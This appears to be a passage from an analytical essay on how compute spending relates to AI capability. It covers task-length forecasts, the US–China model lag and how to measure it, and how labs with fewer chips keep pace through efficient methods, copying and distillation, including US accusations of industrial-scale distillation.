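For a lab deciding how much to spend, measures without a ceiling probably better reflect the value of what it sells, because customers pay for longer and harder work as soon as models can do it. But a model that can handle tasks 200 times as long isn't necessarily worth 200 times as much, since people can divide many long projects into shorter parts.

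The mathematics also assumes that the spending gap keeps growing, which requires revenue to keep up. If both developers' compute grew at the same rate, the gap in ECI points would stay constant. A leading lab that keeps its discoveries secret slows the small developer, but on measures with a ceiling the small developer still catches up eventually if any shared progress continues.

### Compute spent on answers

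Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts at a problem. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson adopt a simple model in which the two uses are interchangeable, so doubling the training compute and halving the compute for each answer leaves performance unchanged. If so, a lab with a weaker AI model could make up some of the difference by using more compute for each answer.

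The gains from using more compute per answer seem to run out sooner than the gains from training. Fogelson and colleagues report that benchmark scores improve predictably with more compute per answer over a wide range and then level off. Board-game programs also eventually stop getting stronger with more compute per move. Returns to compute per answer diminish sharply on METR's task-length measure too, even though it has no upper limit. So even on a measure where spending more on training gives an advantage, spending more on running the model may not.

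### Task length if compute grows more slowly

Since task length has no ceiling, it should be sensitive to a slowdown in compute. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, tasks get longer through larger training runs and through better algorithms, which depend only on experiment compute. In growth rates:

growth of task length = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

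The 0.45 is the effect of compute measured within two model families. If r is 0.95, the estimate for OpenAI, and both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the formula predicts that task length grows 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold growth in METR's record. If both kinds of compute only doubled each year, task length would grow 1.85-fold a year and take about 14 months to double instead of seven.

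The formula works only if the 0.45 stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest models used about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each group, and 95 percent after they corrected for models with too little training text for their size. The largest models gained slightly less than this slope predicts.

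*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a partial check on the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, because Ho, Denain and colleagues also related their capability scale to METR's task lengths. Multiplying the two slopes they found gives an exponent of 0.62, compared with 0.45 in the Whitfill estimate. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute would then lengthen tasks about 4.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

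Whitfill and colleagues forecast that, under OpenAI's projected slowdown, models that complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate will arrive four years later than they otherwise would. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Both figures assume that compute growth holds steady after 2030 and that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate.

The delay is longer for more demanding goals because models reach them after more years of slow growth. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a goal that models would have reached in one year takes two, a delay of one year. A goal they would have reached in four years takes eight, a delay of four years.

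The delays grow if the slight levelling off among the largest models is real. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, models that succeed at week-long tasks half the time arrive seven years late instead of two, because each gain in task length takes more compute than the last.

The projected delay depends as much on the assumed doubling time as on the slowdown. The forecast continues METR's seven-month doubling time, but Ho, Denain and colleagues note that METR saw signs of a four-month doubling time from 2024. Their own extrapolation projects that models will complete 17-week tasks half the time by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. At that pace, models would pass month-long tasks before most of the projected slowdown, and only longer tasks would face a large delay.

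## Do the labs and countries that spend most have the best models?

The country that spends more has the better models, but spending is much less closely related to model quality among individual labs. American labs have about ten times as many chips as Chinese labs, and every model to top the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, though Chinese labs trail by only months. Among individual labs, Meta and xAI have spent heavily on models that scored below those of rivals with less compute.

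### How large is the American advantage?

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top five American labs have, on average, chips with the same total speed as 1.37 million Nvidia B300s, a recent high-end chip. The average for the top five Chinese labs is 130,000. The report puts the ratio at 10, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. The ratio is 6.2 for memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data in and out of memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model can produce answers, so Chinese labs are at less of a disadvantage when they run models than the ratio of 10 suggests.

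A few labs hold most of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 1.8 million each, and the other three American labs average about 1.1 million. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has about 350,000, more than half the total for the top five Chinese labs. DeepSeek has about 35,000, about a fiftieth as many as OpenAI.

Other measures of spending give very different ratios.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
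|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Chips, average of the top five labs | 1.37 million | 130,000 | 10 |
| Memory bandwidth, top five labs | – | – | 6.2 |
| AI investment per year, Microsoft and Alibaba | $80 billion | $18 billion | 4.5 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 (Huawei only for China) | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 | 43 to 111 |

The investment figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. They count money that investors put into AI companies, most of which don't build frontier models. They leave out government money and what large companies spend from their own profits, so they probably overstate the American advantage. Kyle Chan gave the Microsoft and Alibaba figures in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The Alibaba figure is the $53 billion it plans to invest over three years. That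 comparison is also imperfect, because Microsoft builds data centres for other companies as well as itself.

David Feith cites the production estimates in a piece for the Hudson Institute, another think tank. They also come from the Institute for Progress. The gap in production is much wider than the gap in chips held because Chinese labs also use American chips. If they lost access to those chips, the ratio of 10 would grow.

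The chip ratio gives a rough prediction of the lag between models. Judging by Meta's Llama families, Chinese labs with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the training compute should be 7 to 13 months behind. If they also had to discover every algorithm themselves, they would be about two years behind.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese labs had about a tenth of the American labs' compute throughout that period, this is about the lag we would expect if their algorithms were equally good.

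Comparisons from 2026 mostly show shorter lags, but many cover open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. The two groups overlap heavily because Chinese labs released the strongest open models that year. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to the news site The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The UK AISI estimates are the best evidence that the lag has shortened, because the same organisation made both.

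The newest comparison, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), reported on 4 December that the model had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the 0-to-100 Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. A week earlier, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) had warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could push Chinese models' lag up to nine months.

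The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, but behind the leading American ones. The following spring, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

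CAISI's method resembles the ECI's. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

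CAISI belongs to a government that wants American labs to lead, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 falls within the British range. But the public record may be incomplete. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited press reports that CAISI was blocked from publishing model assessments.

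### How to calculate a lag

Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score almost never equals one that a leader reached earlier, and this can change the measured lag by months. On 7 April 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which has an ECI of 149.9 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 eight months earlier. On 20 April, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.6. The first American model above that score was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. China's best score rose by less than two points in those two weeks, but its lag fell by three months, because Gemini 3 Pro had raised the American record from about 150 to 153.5 in one step.

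The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compares three ways to measure the lag. Counting from the release of the American model that scored just above the follower makes the lag too short, because a steadily improving frontier would have passed the follower's score earlier. Counting from the American model just below makes it too long. The third way is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. The table shows the results for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

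| Index | Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | Nearest American models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |

scaling01 prefers trend lines because one unusually good model moves them only a little. The drawback is that they are slow to register a real change of pace. The ECI rows use a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI later put it at 157.3, which gives a lag of a little over four months.

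All four figures are backward lags, which measure how long ago the American frontier was at the follower's present level. A company or government needs the forward lag to know how long its advantage will last. This is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimates it for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, and puts the model's ECI at about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after that release. Trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone reach it in a little under nine months. If both countries improved at the same steady rate, the forward and backward lags would be equal. The forward lag is longer here because Mythos Preview was a large jump above the earlier American trend.

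Jumps like this may also explain why Epoch AI's two measures of how far open models trail the frontier seem to disagree. The average lag is four months, but the average gap is 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months. When a leader's score jumps, a follower can match the previous record soon after it was set and still be far behind the new one.

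Release dates can also be a poor measure of who is ahead, because labs use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the partners did. If American labs hold models back longer than Chinese labs, perhaps to test their safety, lags based on release dates understate the American lead.

### Why the gap depends on the test

Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which chess federations also use to rank players. The American model was 39 points ahead, which is 2.7 percent of the best models' score of around 1,450.

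The zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the 39-point gap would shrink to 1.6 percent with no change in the votes. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. The same problem affects any percentage gap calculated on such a scale, possibly including the "around 3 percent, the lowest on record" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

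A 56 percent win rate is a small advantage, but it measures how often people prefer one model's answer, and many questions are too easy to separate two good models. CAISI's 460-point difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is based on how often each model solves hard tasks.

Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on some of CAISI's tests.

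| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 81 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, not public) | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 32 |

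The first three benchmarks are public, and both models score high on them, so there is little room for a gap to appear. The two private benchmarks show gaps of more than 30 points. One explanation is that developers train on tests they can see. However, the widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public, so difficulty must account for part of the pattern. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on that test from a subset of the tasks.)

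GLM-5.2's results fit the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both at most about two months older. CAISI measured 42 percent for GLM-5.2 and 61 percent for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, but GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher on one of the school mathematics contests.

Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding but did far worse than some of them at advanced math. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its first place in Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on those tests and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, so people preferred Kimi's work to Claude's about 57 percent of the time. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent.

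Kimi K3 was also well behind on cybersecurity in joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to use one to run its own code on the target machine, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. The tests were preliminary and covered only cybersecurity.

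Whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones depends on the index. Using the same method for both indexes, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but will never catch up on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, so the leaders' scores rise more slowly as they approach it. More than half of its weight goes to office-style tasks and short coding problems. The ECI has no maximum, so it is a better measure of a lead at the frontier. The Artificial Analysis index may be more useful to a customer who wants cheap help with ordinary work.

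### Do labs with more chips have better models?

The next table shows each lab's best ECI score for a generally available model by the end of April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

| Lab | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
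| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

Each of these American labs is ahead of each of the Chinese ones, as expected from a tenfold difference in compute. Within each country, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. For example, the 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5. The order also changes. Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161, would have put Anthropic first. Google held the record in November 2025 but had fallen behind Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index by July 2026, according to scaling01.

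Meta is one of the four American companies that spend most on data centres, but its models have fallen further behind than that spending would suggest. In April, Muse Spark was only about two months behind the frontier on the ECI. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's newer Muse Wonder 44 points and Claude Fable 5.2 65 points. That 21-point gap is nearly twice the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese start-up. Meta's real gap may be smaller, because the score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, its stronger version.

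xAI is the clearest case of compute without matching results. The next table lists five models released within six weeks in the summer of 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

| Model | Lab | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
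| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.5 |

Compute predicts the broad order of the models, since the two largest training runs produced the two best models and the smallest produced the weakest. It is much worse at predicting the size of the differences. On these estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times the compute of GPT-5, which should have made it 7 to 13 points better if the two labs had equally good algorithms. Instead it scored 2.6 points lower, a shortfall worth at least eight months of progress at the frontier. The compute figures for both models are speculative, but even the fivefold ratio mentioned earlier would predict that Grok 4 would be clearly better.

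Alibaba's model and gpt-oss-120b used almost the same compute, but Alibaba's scored nearly six points higher. Algorithms, data and post-training can therefore matter as much as a several-fold difference in compute. xAI's earlier Grok 3 used almost 90 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1 and scored slightly lower, though the comparison is unfair to xAI because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and the tested version of Grok 3 is not.

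DeepSeek has done unusually well for its compute. With a tenth of ByteDance's chips, it released the model that CAISI called the most capable Chinese one it had tested by spring 2026. Judging by its accounts for the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent less than a tenth as much on research compute that year as Anthropic did. Yet scaling01 finds that Z.ai's best ECI scores have been rising by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than OpenAI's.

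ByteDance has the most chips in China, but the Chinese models that CAISI singled out in its reports came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. This is weak evidence that ByteDance's models are worse, because all of those models have open weights, and a strong closed model from ByteDance would not have been among them.

### Why today's chips don't explain today's models

A lab's current stock of chips is a poor measure of what went into its current models. A model released in November 2026 finished most of its training months earlier, on the smaller stock the lab had then, and it depends on algorithms from years of earlier research. Anthropic and OpenAI now have equal stocks of chips, but they trained most of their existing models with unequal ones. If their stocks grew as fast as their spending on compute, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, Anthropic had about 450,000 chips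 a year ago and OpenAI about 600,000.

The same assumption lets us convert a gap in chips into a gap in time. ByteDance now has about as many chips as Anthropic had 14 months ago. DeepSeek has about as many as Anthropic had nearly three years ago, but by CAISI's measure its V4 Pro model was only eight months behind the American frontier.

New chips also take time to improve a lab's algorithms. In the earlier example of a lab that doubles its research effort, only a little over a third of the eventual gain arrives in the first year. A young lab such as xAI can build a huge data centre in a few months but has had less time to turn compute into better methods, which may be why Grok 4 gained so little from its training run.

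A strong model can also lead to more spending, because it attracts customers and investors whose money lets the lab buy more chips. Anthropic raised its money largely on the strength of its models, so its large stock of chips is partly a result of its success. Meta and xAI are better tests of the effect of money alone, because Meta's money comes mainly from advertising and xAI's depends heavily on Elon Musk's ability to raise funds. Both have done worse than their compute would predict. Two companies can't settle the question, but they suggest that a simple comparison of chips and scores overstates the effect of spending.

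*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into those Chinese labs produce with their own compute, talent and data, and those they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. A lag of four or seven months reflects both, so it can't show how far Chinese labs' own spending would have taken them.

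## Why do labs with far less computing power stay within months of the leaders?

A lab that is short of chips can invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its models on the outputs of stronger models. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether each approach helps labs with little compute more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

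### Inventing more efficient methods

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small lab that invents good methods. Its multi-head latent attention compresses what a model keeps in memory about the text it has already processed. Its group relative policy optimisation reduces the computing power needed to train a model by trial and error. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training reinforces the attempts that did better than average.

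DeepSeek has also worked on attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. DeepSeek's sparse attention makes only the most relevant comparisons. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Z.ai has adopted this method and that Moonshot has designed a different form of attention that also needs less computation and handles up to a million tokens.

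Some analysts conclude that scarce computing power has made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group makes this case in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), saying that Chinese labs cut the calculations in attention about tenfold while American labs at first just used more compute. Ho accepts part of the argument, because a lab with huge training runs loses more when a risky idea fails and so may prefer proven methods.

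He still expects the richer labs to find improvements at least as fast. They can run more experiments, and some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer, help most in large training runs. They also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, though a lab with fewer chips might have been able to develop them.

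Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is no faster than the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training across the whole field, although the two measures may not be fully comparable. Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the research institute Ai2, quotes Moonshot's figure in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, where he describes Chinese labs as far more capital-efficient than American ones. A few months earlier he had thought them only slightly more efficient.

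Some of his explanations have little to do with better methods. Chinese researchers cost less, catching up is cheaper than inventing the next big idea, and Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their compute for research. Company accounts support the last explanation. In 2025, research took about 60 percent of compute spending at Anthropic, 79 percent at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai. At those shares, a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a six- to eightfold gap in research compute. This advantage shrinks as Chinese labs win customers, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3.

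### Copying the leaders' ideas

Ideas spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or infer from public information how a rival's system works. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because labs then put more effort into reproducing it.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is one of Ho's examples. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. DeepMind published the details on the same day the team published its own paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute.

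Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If OpenAI had finished o1 well before the announcement, copying took longer than these intervals.

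But copying has limits. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on experiments as on final training runs, so even with copying they have to find out what works. Ho cites a study of spillovers in other industries, in which a company's market value rises 2 to 3 percent when firms with similar technology do 10 percent more research. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase in those firms' research, the company's value would rise by 60 to 100 percent. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but this effect is much smaller than tenfold.

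Ideas also flow to the leaders. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its own model, Inkling.

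Ho takes this two-way flow as a reason to doubt that copying favours labs with little compute, but a follower gains more than a leader when each has equal access to the other's ideas. Suppose a leader does ten times as much research as a follower, and the two share everything they find. The follower can then draw on 11 times as much research as it does itself, and the leader on only 1.1 times as much. Copying can therefore remove most of a leader's advantage in algorithms, but not its advantage in training compute, so it doesn't close the whole gap.

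### Training on the leaders' answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original technique, the student model learns the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Labs don't reveal these probabilities to customers, so rivals collect finished answers instead.

Training on another model's answers saves compute because a lab can obtain a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

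DeepSeek likewise used answers from its own R1 to train smaller versions of Qwen. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME and MATH are sets of problems from school mathematics contests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Size (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
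| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but loses more than half on the other two. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Ho estimates that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed by several-fold for GPQA and a hundredfold or more for MATH, so judging it by MATH alone would greatly overstate the savings.

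The evidence on broader abilities is thinner. Ai2's Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. From this, Ho guesses that distillation can save several-fold in compute without much loss of breadth, but he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills.

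Distillation also needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token counts in the table use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, from *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects).

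| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 |

For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their models' post-training noticeably, but DeepSeek collected too little to matter. DeepSeek's token count alone doesn't show that, since it is close to what the company used to train the Qwen models. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and rewrite politically sensitive ones, which would do less to transfer Claude's skills.

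The biggest limit on distillation is that the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace that practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as a way to get this learning started. A model that never solves a problem gets no signal to learn from, and distilled examples help it reach its first successes. Further progress depends on the lab's own practice tasks and engineering. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without distilled examples, and it worked, though less efficiently.

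Millidge also argues that American labs do something similar with people. Their data suppliers pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but answers from a strong model are cheaper and quicker to get. If he is right, losing access to American models would mainly raise Chinese labs' costs, with less effect on their eventual capability.

Whether distillation can take a follower past the leader is also disputed. Ho thinks copying and distillation mainly help labs catch up, and that a lab has to invent something to get ahead. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic training Sonnet on Opus's outputs.

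### What the three methods add up to

Ho concludes that these methods probably narrow a tenfold gap in compute severalfold without closing it. He bases this mostly on distillation and stresses how limited the evidence is.

His guess fits the measured lags well. If a tenfold gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold, the slopes measured for the ECI imply a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 7 to 13 months for the full gap. The UK AI Security Institute also estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because "several times" could mean twofold or fivefold, and Chinese labs may be closer to the leaders on benchmarks than in real use.

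Part of the reason may be that the gap in computing power is smaller than it appears. Chan lists smuggled chips and compute rented abroad among the likely reasons that Chinese labs have kept up. Both work by giving a lab more compute, not by helping it use compute more efficiently.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They said Beijing tacitly encourages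 distillation but does not direct it.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accuses American companies of distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the US uses the issue to hold back Chinese firms. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, they said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no commitments.

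There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Anthropic traced accounts used for distillation to particular labs, and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents found descriptions of the practice. Sources disagree about how much it helped. The same US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a middle position, attributing Chinese labs' progress "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models.

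Three pieces of evidence suggest that the US official overstates the effect:

- Claude Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3, which left little time to collect answers and train on them. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher. It certainly can't have helped the original Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025.
- MiniMax made nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot and almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek. But Moonshot and DeepSeek built models that CAISI singled out as the strongest from China. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic counted only the use of Claude that it detected.
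- Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said that distillation cannot explain how well Kimi K3 performs, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His company has complained about distillation for years, so the remark goes against its interest.

Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, when examples copied from other models supplied a larger share of the gain from post-training. It is still useful when a lab extends a model to a new field, such as research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a Chinese lab may learn as much from an older or open model as from the newest American one.

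None of this measures the effect directly. To do that, a lab would have to train two versions of a frontier model, one with American data and one without, and publish the results.

### Rising efficiency also helps the leaders

Followers would gain on old capabilities even if nobody copied or distilled anything, because training gets cheaper every year. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to reach. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more capability.

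Suppose that every year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute. A model that costs $100 million to train now will cost about $24 million in a year and less than $6 million in two, so more developers will be able to afford it. But a leader that still spends $100 million will have 4.2 times as much effective compute after one year, enough for about six to nine more ECI points. The leader will therefore have a better model by the time a smaller company can afford to train today's best one.

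Pilz, Heim and Brown assume that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements and that each developer's budget stays constant. Relaxing these assumptions can widen or narrow the gap between leaders and other developers. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their algorithms secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows where performance has a ceiling, and an open release of a leader's model lets others skip the training cost.

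Heim and Pilz care most about dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software. The largest developers will probably reach these first. Until smaller developers reach them too, governments and companies have time to prepare defences, including tools built with the leaders' newer models. In some fields, such as biology, attackers may have an advantage that better models can't offset.

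### What would make catching up harder?

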